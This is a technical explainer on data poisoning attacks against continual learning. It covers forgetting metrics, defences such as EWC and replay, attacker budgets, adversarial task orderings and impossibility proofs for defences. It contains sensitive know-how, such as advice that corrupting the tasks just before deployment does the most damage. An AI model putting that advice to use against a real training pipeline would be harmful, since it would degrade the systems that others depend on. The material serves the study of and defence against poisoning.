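# Adversarial data corruption in continual learning: how forgetting and attack budgets interact across sequential tasks

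## Continual learning, forgetting and the attacker's budget

Continual learning is the training of a single model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. A task is a batch of training data with something in common, such as images of a few new classes of object. Developers usually train neural networks on all the data together, after collecting and shuffling them. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that when relevant new data arrive, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch despite the cost. Training on the new data alone would be cheaper, but it causes a large loss of performance on earlier tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

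Training on tasks in sequence also creates a security problem. Anyone who supplies or handles the data for one task can carry out data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. The learner then trains on the altered task alone, often without clean examples from older tasks to counteract the changes. The damage depends on how much the attacker can alter, which tasks the attacker can reach, and how the learner protects old knowledge.

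### Ten digits in five tasks

Split MNIST is a standard small example. It divides MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, into five tasks: zeros and ones, then twos and threes, and so on up to eights and nines. *FSC-Net* (2025) reports about 12,000 training images and 2,000 test images per task.

Training moves the network's parameters (the numerical weights on its connections) in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of error on the current images. During the second task those images are all twos and threes, so zeros and ones contribute nothing to the loss, and the parameters drift away from the values that suited them. If the network has one output per digit, each image of a three also directly raises the output for "three" and lowers the others, including "zero" and "one", and there are no images of zeros or ones to raise those again. Experiments by McCloskey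 and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that the many small changes do not mostly cancel out, as early researchers had hoped. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to the network being too small.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the question at test time. In a February 2026 preprint, de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units on Split MNIST and got these accuracies (the two protective methods, EWC and replay, come up below):

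| Training | Choosing among all ten digits | Told which pair of digits it is |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| One task after another, no protection | 19.3% | 98.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 19.8% | 97.2% |
| Replay from 200 stored images | 71.1% | 98.6% |

A score of 19.3% is about what a network would get by recognising only eights and nines. In the right-hand column, the same unprotected training appears to do almost no harm. The literature calls the harder setting class-incremental and the easier one task-incremental. In a further setting, domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same (is this digit even or odd?) while the inputs change from task to task. A claim about an attack is hard to interpret without knowing which setting it refers to.

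Stability is the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity is the ability to acquire new knowledge. A network whose parameters freeze after the first task is perfectly stable but learns nothing more. Average accuracy does not distinguish stability from plasticity. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that scores 0% on an old task and 100% on a new one has the same average as one with those scores reversed.

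### Measuring what the learner loses

The usual measures start from a grid of test accuracies that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after the model has finished training on task $i$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned each one and the end of the sequence:

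$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

Negative values mean forgetting. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, preferred to measure the fall from the best accuracy the model ever had on the task before the last one:

$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{l<T}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

In their example, accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 when the model learns it, rises to 0.8 after task 2, and then falls to 0.6 and 0.5. Forgetting is 0.3, but the change that enters backward transfer is only −0.2, because it is measured from the initial 0.7 and leaves out the temporary gain. To measure plasticity, they defined intransigence as the accuracy a reference model reaches on a task when trained on all the data so far, minus the continual learner's accuracy just after learning that task. The formulas remain in use, for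 example in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026).

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that accuracy is a poor proxy for forgetting, because a learner can lose knowledge with no immediate change in its score, and because measures based on accuracy mix the loss of old knowledge with useful adaptation. This objection is less serious for judging an attack, since the harm in question is usually lost accuracy, but the formulas do call for two cautions. First, the informative number is the difference between a poisoned run and a clean one, because forgetting can be severe without any attack. On a split version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports a backward transfer of −96.39 percentage points for unprotected training and −45.35 for replay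 with 500 stored examples, both on clean data and in the class-incremental setting. An attacker therefore has almost nothing left to erase in the unprotected case. Second, an attack that stops the model from learning task $j$ at all lowers $R_{j,j}$, which makes backward transfer look better.

### Three ways to protect old tasks

Regularisation adds a penalty on moving the parameters away from their previous values. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the general update as

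$$w_t\in\arg\min_{w}\left[L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,(w-w_{t-1})^\top H_t\,(w-w_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $L_t(w)$ is the average loss of parameters $w$ on the examples of the current task, and $w_{t-1}$ holds the parameters after the previous task. The second term is half the squared distance from $w_{t-1}$, where the matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty in each direction. With $H_t=0$ the learner has no protection against forgetting, and as $H_t$ grows without limit the parameters freeze, so $H_t$ sets the balance between stability and plasticity. Elastic weight consolidation uses a diagonal $H_t$ whose entry for each parameter is proportional to the Fisher information, which is large when a small change in the parameter would alter the network's predictions a lot. The original method keeps a separate penalty for every earlier task and matches the formula exactly only for two tasks, while Chaudhry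 and colleagues keep a single running average. The table above shows that elastic weight consolidation is weak in the class-incremental setting, and a better importance matrix does not fix this. As de Haan and colleagues explain, the penalty depends only on the parameters, while the push against old outputs differs from image to image, so no fixed correction can cancel it. A related method, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the network's outputs on the current data instead of changes in its parameters.

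Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training on the current one, and the learner minimises the sum of the two losses. The examples usually come from a buffer of stored past data. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that the buffer can be small because retaining something is usually easier than learning it, though they still consider constant retraining a serious concern. The alternative is to train a second model to generate imitations of old data, which avoids storage, but good generators are hard to train, particularly on complex data or one task at a time. An earlier copy of the network often labels the generated inputs, so its mistakes can come back as training data.

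Parameter isolation gives each task its own parameters. In the extreme case, each task has a separate network, so later training cannot change what was learned earlier. However, learning one task no longer helps with the others, and the model must either grow or divide its capacity. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried this on twenty tasks of rotated digits, using an independent predictor for each task, each with a twentieth of the hidden units. After five passes over the data, backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.89 for one full-size network trained on shuffled data. The system must also be given or infer the task each input belongs to. Some methods relax this requirement by adding a new feature extractor for each task, freezing the old ones and feeding all of them into a shared classifier.

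### Who reaches the data, and with what knowledge

Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, name several people who could tamper with a later task: a malicious employee, an intruder on the database server, an outside firm that runs the training, or someone who plants manipulated material where developers will collect their next batch. These are possible routes, and the paper does not document a case of their use. The sequence itself makes the job easier. In ordinary training a single supplier contributes a small part of the whole. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, observe that in continual learning the same supplier may fill an entire small task. Most standard defences look for a corrupted minority among clean examples, and here there may be no clean majority. (Perturbing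 inputs at test time, after training is over, is a different problem.)

An attacker may or may not know the model's current parameters, the training method, the data of past tasks and the data of future ones. Hu and Duan assume a strong adversary who sees the current model and dataset but not the earlier datasets, which the learner has also discarded. Pawlak and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who has only the data of one task. Of the six earlier attacks in their comparison, four need data from more than one task and four need the trained model; only one needs neither. An attacker could plausibly get data from a future task, because developers may have collected the next batch before training on it. Kluss and Bunzel's simplest attacks need the data of one task and a label or images from another. Their gradient-based attacks also need the model and the training method, or a good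 imitation of the model.

Theorists assume a strong attacker because a defence that holds against one also holds against weaker attackers. Assuming a weaker attacker is useful in experiments, where a successful attack is more alarming if the attacker knows little.

### What a budget limits

The attack budget is the limit on what the attacker may do. It can apply to the number of tasks, the share of examples within a task, the size of each change, or how visible the result is to the victim.

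Hu and Duan write $K$ for the number of corrupted tasks. They call an attack frequent if $K$ grows in proportion to the length $T$ of the sequence, and infrequent if $K$ stays below a fixed number however long the sequence becomes. Because the definitions depend on how $K$ grows with $T$, no single experiment can show which kind of attack it contains. For example, they test infrequent attacks by corrupting 10 tasks out of 100, which would also fit a frequent attack that always corrupts a tenth of the tasks.

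Within a corrupted task, experimenters usually set the share and the size separately. Pawlak and colleagues choose what percentage of the classes to touch, what percentage of the images in each, and how severely to blur or otherwise degrade an image on a scale from 1 to 5. The theory folds share and size into one quantity, $M$, the expected squared size of the whole corruption $\eta_t$ of task $t$:

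$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\eta_t\rVert_F^2\right]\le M$$

The norm adds up the squares of all the changes, so altering 12,000 numbers by 0.1 each gives the same total, 120, as altering 120 numbers by 1 each. "Bounded" here means that $M$ may grow with $T$, but more slowly than $T$ does.

Two attacks with the same $M$ can differ in whether they shift the average of the data. Suppose the task is to predict a number. Adding 1 to every target value shifts the average (shifted corruption). Adding 1 or −1 on the toss of a coin has the same $M$ but adds only zero-mean noise (non-shifted corruption), which tends to average out over many examples. Hu and Duan prove that against some combinations of frequency, size and shift, no choice of $H_t$ can guarantee that the error vanishes.

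Whether the victim notices an attack depends on what they check. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) presents one version of its attack for a victim who never tests the model on the newest task and another for a victim who does. Testing protects the victim less than one might expect. Pawlak and colleagues point out that the victim normally takes validation images from the same delivery as the training data, so the attacker has corrupted those as well. The victim also does not know beforehand what accuracy the model should reach on a new task.

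### Erasing, planting and blocking

General surveys such as *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) classify attacks by the attacker's objectives and knowledge, among other features. In continual learning, it also matters whether an attack damages what the model has already learned or affects its later behaviour. One attacker may corrupt a new task's data so that training on it makes the model forget earlier tasks more than usual. Another may want to plant something lasting, typically a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. Forgetting can hinder this second attack because later training may remove the backdoor.

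The remaining aim is to block new learning. Kluss and Bunzel use the term "learning blocker" for corrupted data in one task that reduce how well a model can learn the current or a later task. In their example, a single corrupted batch could stop a cancer-detection system from recognising the next newly discovered type of cancer. They present plasticity as a new target for attack, although Pawlak and colleagues had already measured the damage that one corrupted task does to later tasks. A single attack can also lower accuracy on both old and future tasks.

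### Two meanings of "worst case"

For a continual learner, theorists usually judge the model by its excess risk, the expected loss of the learned model minus that of the best model in the class, here summed over all the tasks. Hu and Duan treat the worst case as a game at each task $t$, with $\mathcal{R}_t(w_t)$ as the excess risk over the tasks so far:

$$\min_{H_t}\max_{\eta_t}\mathcal{R}_t(w_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\eta_t\rVert_F^2\right]\le M$$

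The defender chooses the regulariser, expecting the attacker to respond with the most harmful corruption that the budget $M$ allows. A proved upper bound on the harm from that corruption covers every attack within the budget. An experiment tests particular attacks, so it can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the most harmful attack it tried.

An online learner works in rounds. It commits to a choice $w_t$, then sees the loss function $\ell_t$ for that round, and adjusts. The measure is regret, its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

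$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t)-\min_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w)$$

The worst case is the largest regret that any permitted sequence of losses can produce. If an adversary corrupts up to $K$ of the rounds, robust regret counts only the uncorrupted ones. Excess risk evaluates the current model on every task so far, so forgotten tasks count in full. Regret, by contrast, counts the loss from each round once, when it occurs, so forgetting an early round increases regret only if similar data return.

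## How bad forgetting can get when the data are clean

An adversary can damage a continual learner without altering any examples, by choosing the tasks and their order. Such an adversary has $K=0$ and $M=0$, so the harm it can do is the baseline to which any corruption adds. The theory is most complete for linear regression, where each task is a set of linear equations.

### Learning as repeated projection

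*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a model with $d$ parameters $w$ that predicts a number from an input $x$ as $w^\top x$. Task $m$ has a matrix $X_m$, whose rows are the inputs, and a list $y_m$ of correct outputs. Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has parameters, so infinitely many choices of $w$ fit it exactly. These solutions form a flat set, such as a line or a plane. The paper also assumes that at least one $w$ fits every task, so a learner with all the data could solve them all, and it writes $w^\star$ for the smallest such $w$.

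The learner has no buffer and no explicit penalty. It runs gradient descent on each task, starting from its current parameters, until the error on that task is zero. In this setting gradient descent ends at the nearest solution:

$$w_t=\arg\min_{w}\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad X_t w=y_t$$

This is a projection of the old parameters onto the new task's set of solutions. A regularised learner that penalises every direction equally converges to this point as the penalty shrinks to zero.

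The process is easy to draw on paper when there are two parameters and one example per task. The parameters are a point, each task is a straight line, and all the lines cross at $w^\star$. To learn a task, the learner moves from its current point to the nearest point on that task's line, which never takes it farther from $w^\star$. If the inputs have length 1, the error on an old task is the distance from the current point to that task's line.

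Suppose the learner is on the first line, one unit from $w^\star$, and the second line crosses the first at an angle $\theta$. After the second task the learner is $\cos\theta$ from $w^\star$, and its squared error on the first task is $\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta$. That error is 0.25 at 45 degrees but less than 0.01 at 5 or 85 degrees. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting because the learner barely moves, and nearly perpendicular tasks cause little because it lands close to $w^\star$.

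### An order that erases almost everything

A long sequence of tasks can cause much more forgetting than a single pair. Suppose 100 more tasks follow the first, and each line is turned 0.9 degrees from the one before, so the last is perpendicular to the first. Each projection multiplies the distance to $w^\star$ by $\cos 0.9^\circ$. After all 100, the learner is still 0.988 units from $w^\star$, and its squared error on the first task has risen from 0 to 0.976, out of a maximum of 1.

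The tasks in the middle of the turn are forgotten less, so the average over all tasks is only about one half. Evron and colleagues raise the average by placing most of the tasks close to the first line, nearly at right angles to the last. Consecutive tasks remain similar, which keeps the learner far from $w^\star$. They measure forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. In the worst case over all sequences of $k$ tasks, forgetting approaches 1 as $k$ grows, with a remaining gap of order at most $1/\sqrt{k}$.

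A filter that looks for bad examples would find nothing, because every label is correct. The error on new tasks would not raise suspicion either. In the example with 100 turns, the squared error on each new task before training is about 0.00025, and the sum over all 100 is 0.024. Since $w^\star$ has no error, this sum is also the regret over those rounds. An online learner would therefore have very low regret on a sequence that erases what a continual learner knew. The victim can notice the damage only by testing the model on old tasks again.

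### Why repetition helps

The adversary's sequence works because the early tasks never return. By Pythagoras' theorem, each projection reduces the squared distance to $w^\star$ by the square of the step's length, so the squared step lengths cannot add up to more than the initial squared distance. If a badly forgotten task returns, the learner has to take a long step to fit it again, and this bound limits how many times that can happen.

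For $T\ge 3$ tasks in a repeating cycle, Evron and colleagues prove two upper bounds on worst-case forgetting after $k$ steps, both valid after more than $T$ full cycles. The first, $T^2/\sqrt{k}$, does not depend on the dimension $d$. The second is $(d-r_{\max})T^2/(2k)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent examples in any task. With ten tasks and 1,000 cycles, $k=10{,}000$ and the first bound is 1, which is no better than the trivial bound. If $d-r_{\max}$ is 50, the second is 0.25. Their lower bound on the worst case, $T^2/(24ek)$, is only about 0.00015, so the true worst case could be far below both upper bounds.

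For two tasks, worst-case forgetting is close to $1/(2e(k-1))$, or about 0.009 after ten cycles. The most harmful angle between the two lines falls from 45 degrees after one cycle to about 13 degrees after ten, because the learner approaches $w^\star$ slowly when the lines are close together. Reaching $w^\star$ can take arbitrarily long, but the learner's error on both tasks is small when the lines are that close.

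Later work narrowed the gap for cycles. When each task is a single equation, the learner is running the Kaczmarz method, which solves linear equations one at a time. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) prove in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method* that its squared error falls at least as fast as one over the number of cycles, with a constant that depends on the order of the equations and how strongly their inputs correlate. If the inputs are all perpendicular or all parallel, one cycle is enough. They also find that a fixed cycle beats random order when the correlations are weak, although random order did better in a demonstration by Evron and colleagues with 128 tasks designed to be difficult.

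### Random order and stronger penalties

If the learner draws each task at random, the adversary can still design the tasks but no longer controls their order. The 2022 paper bounded expected forgetting in this setting by $9(d-r_{\text{avg}})/k$, where $r_{\text{avg}}$ is the average number of independent examples per task. Because the bound grows with $d$, it is of little use for a model with millions of parameters. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on $d$ with a bound of order $1/k^{1/4}$. The paper showed that fitting a whole task is the same as taking one step of stochastic gradient descent on a different loss, half the squared distance to that task's set of solutions. A step of size 1 on this loss lands exactly on the nearest solution, so results about stochastic gradient descent carry over.

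They also proved the first bound for a random order in which each task appears only once, of order $1/T^{1/4}$. The tasks that let an adversary erase almost everything therefore do little damage on average when shuffled, provided the sequence is long. Attia and colleagues later improved the bound to $13/\sqrt{k}$, but the loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information below 169 tasks and guarantees only 0.13 at 10,000. A learner that has to train on each delivery as it arrives cannot shuffle the tasks, and one that holds deliveries back to shuffle them must store the data.

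No algorithm can guarantee an expected loss that falls faster than $1/k$ when the tasks come in random order with repeats, because some of them may not have appeared yet. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, were the first to reach this rate. They used a penalty of equal strength in every direction, $H_t=\lambda_t I$, that increases over the sequence:

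$$\lambda_t=\frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2}$$

Here $R$ is the largest spectral norm of any task's input matrix. With 100 tasks, $\lambda_t$ rises from $4.3R^2$ to $219R^2$, so the parameters move less with each task. The learner must know the number of tasks in advance. Taking fewer gradient steps on later tasks has a similar effect. A well-chosen fixed penalty is almost as good, with a rate of $\log k/k$. For 1,000 tasks, with $R$ and the length of $w^\star$ both set to 1, the guarantees are 0.035 for the fixed penalty and 0.020 for the increasing one.

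Levinstein and colleagues left open whether the penalty was necessary. In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong's *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* proved a rate of $1/k^{3/4}$ with no penalty. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* describes how they reached $1/k$ in June. Google's Gemini Deep Think proposed a link to functional analysis, citing a theorem that does not exist, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro then found a proof, which the two researchers checked. In October, Schliserman and Koren's *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* gave a simpler proof and applied it to forgetting in continual regression. So when the order is random, the best rate does not require an increasing penalty.

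All of these rates are averages over random orders, so they don't bound forgetting when an adversary chooses the order. A penalty that uses more memory can keep error on earlier tasks at zero in any order. If $H_t$ contains the full Fisher information matrix from all earlier tasks, the learner can move only in directions that leave its old predictions unchanged, and it can still fit each new task because a joint solution exists. Levinstein and colleagues point out that this can require memory proportional to $d^2$, which is a trillion numbers for a model with a million parameters. Elastic weight consolidation saves memory by keeping only the diagonal of the matrix, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

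### Classification

A classification task restricts the parameters less tightly. For an input $x$ with label $y=\pm1$, the learner needs $y\,w^\top x\ge 1$, which allows every $w$ on one side of a boundary instead of only the points on a line. In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) again assume that a joint solution exists. They prove that as a penalty on moving the parameters shrinks to zero, the learned parameters point in the same direction as those produced by repeated projection onto these larger sets. The learner still never gets farther from the joint solutions, but it may never get close to them.

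The paper's example has 20 tasks in three dimensions, each with a single input of length 1. The inputs are evenly spaced on a circle slightly above the horizontal plane, and the smallest joint solution points straight up with length 10. Neighbouring inputs are so similar that each projection is short, and the learner moves around the circle instead of up towards the joint solution. The paper measures forgetting by the squared shortfall from the required margin of 1, so any value below 1 means no misclassified examples. As the number of tasks grows, the plotted forgetting comes close to its upper bound of 100 at some point in training. This is a numerical observation, without a theorem like the one for regression.

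When tasks recur in a cycle or at random, the learner converges to a joint solution. However, Evron and colleagues show that weighting the penalty by Fisher information does not necessarily prevent forgetting in classification, so this resource-intensive defence may fail there even though it works for regression.

### When the attacker supplies tasks but not the schedule

The constructions so far give the adversary full control over the tasks and their order. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, consider a learner that picks the order by a fixed rule. Under one rule, it trains next on the remaining task whose solutions are farthest from its current parameters. Under the other, it picks the remaining task with the largest error. Both rules avoid the small steps that made the adversary's sequence so harmful.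 They beat random order on 50 artificial regression tasks and on 50 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, the learner trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network.

Both rules can still fail badly. For any $d\ge 30$, there is a collection of $d-1$ tasks with a joint solution on which both end with an average loss of at least $1/8-1/(4d)$, out of a maximum of 1. With 999 tasks in 1,000 dimensions this is about 0.125, and the loss does not shrink as the sequence gets longer. The designer of these tasks predicts the schedule without changing it. An attacker who can submit tasks to a learner with a predictable rule could in principle do the same, but would have to write every task. Allowing the distance rule to repeat tasks reduces its worst-case loss to order $1/k^{1/3}$. Another remedy is to start with the rule and switch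 to random order once the steps become short, which preserves the guarantees for random order without repeats.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to neural networks. Very wide networks behave almost linearly during training, so the linear results have some relevance to them. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the projection view to a class of deep networks trained with a very weak penalty. But the solution sets of these networks are generally curved, and projecting onto a curved set can move the learner farther from a joint solution, so the argument about a fixed total of squared steps no longer holds. The results also assume that a joint solution exists, and an attacker who can change labels may be able to make that assumption false.

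## When corruption counts most, and which attacks no regulariser can defeat

An adversary who can change the data as well as the task order must choose which tasks to corrupt. Hu and Duan prove their impossibility result with a one-parameter learner, and the same model shows exactly how much the timing of an attack matters.

### A learner with one parameter

Suppose each task supplies one number $y_t$, which is a fixed truth $w^*$ plus random noise $\varepsilon_t$. The learner has to estimate $w^*$, and an attacker can add a corruption $\eta_t$ to the number. With half the squared error as the loss, the regularised update is a weighted average of the old estimate and the new number:

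$$w_t=c_t\,w_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(y_t+\eta_t),\qquad c_t=\frac{H_t}{1+H_t}$$

A penalty of $H_t=9$ gives $c_t=0.9$, so the learner moves a tenth of the way towards the new number. With no penalty it moves all the way. Subtracting $w^*$ from both sides gives the error $e_t=w_t-w^*$:

$$e_t=c_t\,e_{t-1}+(1-c_t)(\varepsilon_t+\eta_t)$$

Applying this formula over and over shows that the final error contains the noise and corruption of every task $s$, multiplied by a weight:

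$$\beta_{s,T}=(1-c_s)\,c_{s+1}c_{s+2}\cdots c_T$$

The factor $1-c_s$ is how far the learner moved at task $s$, and each later $c_t$ is the share of that move that remains after task $t$. Later training therefore dilutes old corruption at the same rate as old clean data. The weights sum to 1 minus the product of all the $c_t$, and that product is the share of the learner's initial error that remains at the end.

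### Early and late corruption

The following numbers are worked examples and do not come from Hu and Duan's paper. With $c=0.9$, a shift of 10 in the newest task moves the estimate by 1.0, and 20 further clean tasks reduce that error to 0.12. The last 22 tasks carry 90% of the total weight, so an attacker who knows when the developer will deploy the model does the most damage by corrupting the tasks just before deployment.

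Suppose the attacker shifts ten of 100 tasks by 10 each. The table gives the error after task 100 for three penalty schedules, ignoring noise and assuming the learner starts at the truth. The last column shows how far each learner falls behind the truth if there is no attack but the truth moves by $v$ per task.

| Penalty | First ten tasks shifted | Every tenth task shifted | Last ten tasks shifted | Lag behind a moving truth |
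|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $H_t=9$ | 0.0005 | 1.5 | 6.5 | $9v$ |
| Rising by 1 per task, $H_t=t-1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | $49.5v$ |
| Rising by 2 per task, $H_t=2(t-1)$ | 3.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $66v$ |

The middle row is an ordinary running average, with $c_t=(t-1)/t$. Every task ends up with weight $1/T$, so the timing of the attack doesn't affect the final error. In general, a task outweighs the one before it exactly when $H_t<1+H_{t-1}$. Late corruption therefore does more harm if the penalty grows by less than 1 per task, and early corruption does more if it grows by more than 1.

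No schedule fixed in advance can beat the running average against an attacker who picks the timing. Once the initial error has gone, the weights add up to 1, so the ten largest of 100 weights must add up to at least a tenth, which is their total under the running average's equal weights. The running average is also close to the best choice without an attack. When every task has one example with input 1, the version of EWC that Hu and Duan use as a benchmark has $H_t=t-1$ plus a small constant.

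Measuring only the final error can miss how the error changes during the sequence. If the attacker shifts the first ten tasks, the running average is off by 10 after task 10 and still off by 5 after task 20. With the fixed penalty and an attack on every tenth task, the error is 1.5 just after each corrupted task and falls to 0.6 before the next. It averages 1.0 over the cycle, the same as for the running average.

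The last column of the table shows the drawback of weighting all tasks equally. After 100 tasks, the running average is at the truth's average position, far behind its current one. An attacker can push the estimate in the direction of the lag, so the two errors add. With the worst timing, the total error is $6.5+9v$ for the fixed penalty and $1.0+49.5v$ for the running average. The running average is therefore the worse choice once the truth moves by more than about 0.14 per task.

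*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses the same trade-off in a detector that tracks the centre of normal network traffic. The detector flags any point farther than a radius $r$ from the centre and updates the centre with the points it accepts. The attacker sends points at the edge of the accepted region to drag the centre towards a malicious request until the detector lets it through. If the detector averages everything it has seen, $i$ attack points after $n$ initial ones move the centre by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. If it gives each new point a fixed weight of $1/n$, they move it by $i/n$ radii. For $n=1{,}000$, moving the centre by three radii takes about 19,000 attack points in the first case and 3,000 in the second. However, the first detector can no longer adjust to legitimate changes in traffic, which is the main purpose of learning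 online. In a test on recorded web traffic, with a detector that discarded the stored point nearest to each new one, displacement also grew linearly, at about half the rate of $i/n$.

Raising a fixed penalty reduces the initial effect of corruption but makes it last longer, because the penalty preserves whatever the learner has already learned, including the corruption. With $H=99$ instead of 9, a shift of 10 in the newest task moves the estimate by 0.1 instead of 1.0. After 25 clean tasks, the learner with the stronger penalty retains slightly more of the shift (0.078 against 0.072), and after 50 it retains about twelve times as much as the other learner.

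Deep networks do not always follow the one-parameter model. Pawlak and colleagues corrupted one of five CIFAR-10 tasks at a time with an attack they call "bait". It degrades the images in half of a task's classes, for example by blurring them, so that the network learns to tell the classes apart by the blur. Corrupting the first task did by far the most harm to later training, whereas the one-parameter model with a fixed penalty predicts almost no harm. A plausible reason is that a network builds later skills on features it learned early, which a single parameter cannot do. Pawlak and colleagues consider this threat manageable, because the developer usually has more control over the first task than over later ones.

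When they raised the regularisation strength from 1 to 10, the relative drop in accuracy on future tasks shrank from 12.6 to 7.4, as one would expect if the network's weights change less. But the drop on past tasks grew from 3.1 to 7.1. Stronger regularisation improves accuracy on past tasks when the data are clean, so the attack probably had more accuracy to remove.

### The budget classes and two impossibility proofs

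Hu and Duan ask whether the error goes to zero as the number of tasks $T$ grows. The answer depends on whether the attack is frequent ($K$ proportional to $T$), whether it is bounded ($M$ growing more slowly than $T$), and whether it shifts the average:

| Frequency | Size | Pattern | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | No guarantee possible |
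| Infrequent | Unbounded | Shifted or not | Yes, with a step that detects and discards suspicious tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Not shifted | Yes, and faster with a regulariser designed for the attack |

Some attacks fall between the classes. For example, if the attacker corrupts $\sqrt{T}$ tasks, $K$ grows without limit but more slowly than $T$. Hu and Duan state that their detection method also covers such cases if the noise rarely takes extreme values.

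The detection step in the third row is necessary because even one corrupted task can make a plain average fail. An attacker who shifts a single task by $T$ moves the running average by 1, however long the sequence is. This attack has $K=1$ and $M=T^2$, so it counts as infrequent and unbounded.

The first impossibility proof concerns frequent, shifted attacks. The attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every task, so $M=\Delta^2$ stays constant. Let $m_t$ be the expected error after task $t$. The noise averages to zero, so the recursion becomes $m_t-\Delta=c_t(m_{t-1}-\Delta)$, and after $T$ tasks

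$$m_T=\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)(e_0-\Delta)$$

Any choice of penalties leads to one of two outcomes. If the product of the $c_t$ does not go to zero, part of the initial error $e_0$ never disappears, even with clean data and no noise. If the product does go to zero, the updates that would move the learner to the truth on clean data move it to the attacker's target, and $m_T$ goes to $\Delta$. The expected squared error is at least $m_T^2$, so it cannot fall below $\Delta^2$ in the limit.

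In the second proof the attacker adds independent, zero-mean noise of variance $M_T$ to every task, and $M_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ or faster. Each task contributes its variance times its squared weight, so the expected squared error is at least $M_T\sum_s\beta_{s,T}^2$. As before, the product of the $c_t$ has to go to zero, or the initial error remains. The weights then add up to nearly 1. The sum of squares of $T$ numbers with a given total is smallest when they are all equal (a consequence of Cauchy's inequality), which gives

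$$\mathbb{E}\left[e_T^2\right]\ge M_T\,\frac{(1-c_1c_2\cdots c_T)^2}{T}$$

If $M_T=T$, the right-hand side approaches 1 as $T$ grows, however the defender sets the penalties. The attack alone gives even the best possible average a squared error of about 1, both with 100 tasks and $M=100$ and with 10,000 tasks and $M=10{,}000$.

The same formula shows why bounded noise is less dangerous. If $M$ stays at 100 while $T$ grows to 10,000, the running average reduces the attack's contribution to 0.01. A fixed penalty does not keep reducing the error in this way. With $c=0.9$, the squared weights add up to about 0.053 for any long sequence, so the squared error never falls below about 5.3% of the noise variance, whether the noise is natural or malicious.

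### What the proofs cover

The paper's abstract says no defence succeeds against an adversary who poisons "a linear proportion of tasks" with unbounded noise or shifts, but the attacker in both proofs corrupts every task. Hu and Duan call some attacks "fundamentally too powerful" in a summary for general readers, but corrupting every task would also defeat a learner that stored all the data. If every number is too high by $\Delta$, the data look exactly like clean data whose true value is $w^*+\Delta$, and a learner can't tell the two apart however much it stores.

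Hu and Duan describe the difficulty as telling malicious changes from legitimate shifts between tasks. In their proof, however, all the tasks share one truth, so there are no legitimate shifts, and the learner must instead tell two possible truths apart. They argue correctly that the result extends to tasks that differ, since a guarantee for the general case would have to include this simple one. But the theorem does not measure the harm done by forgetting, because old and new tasks never conflict in it and a learner that forgot nothing would also fail.

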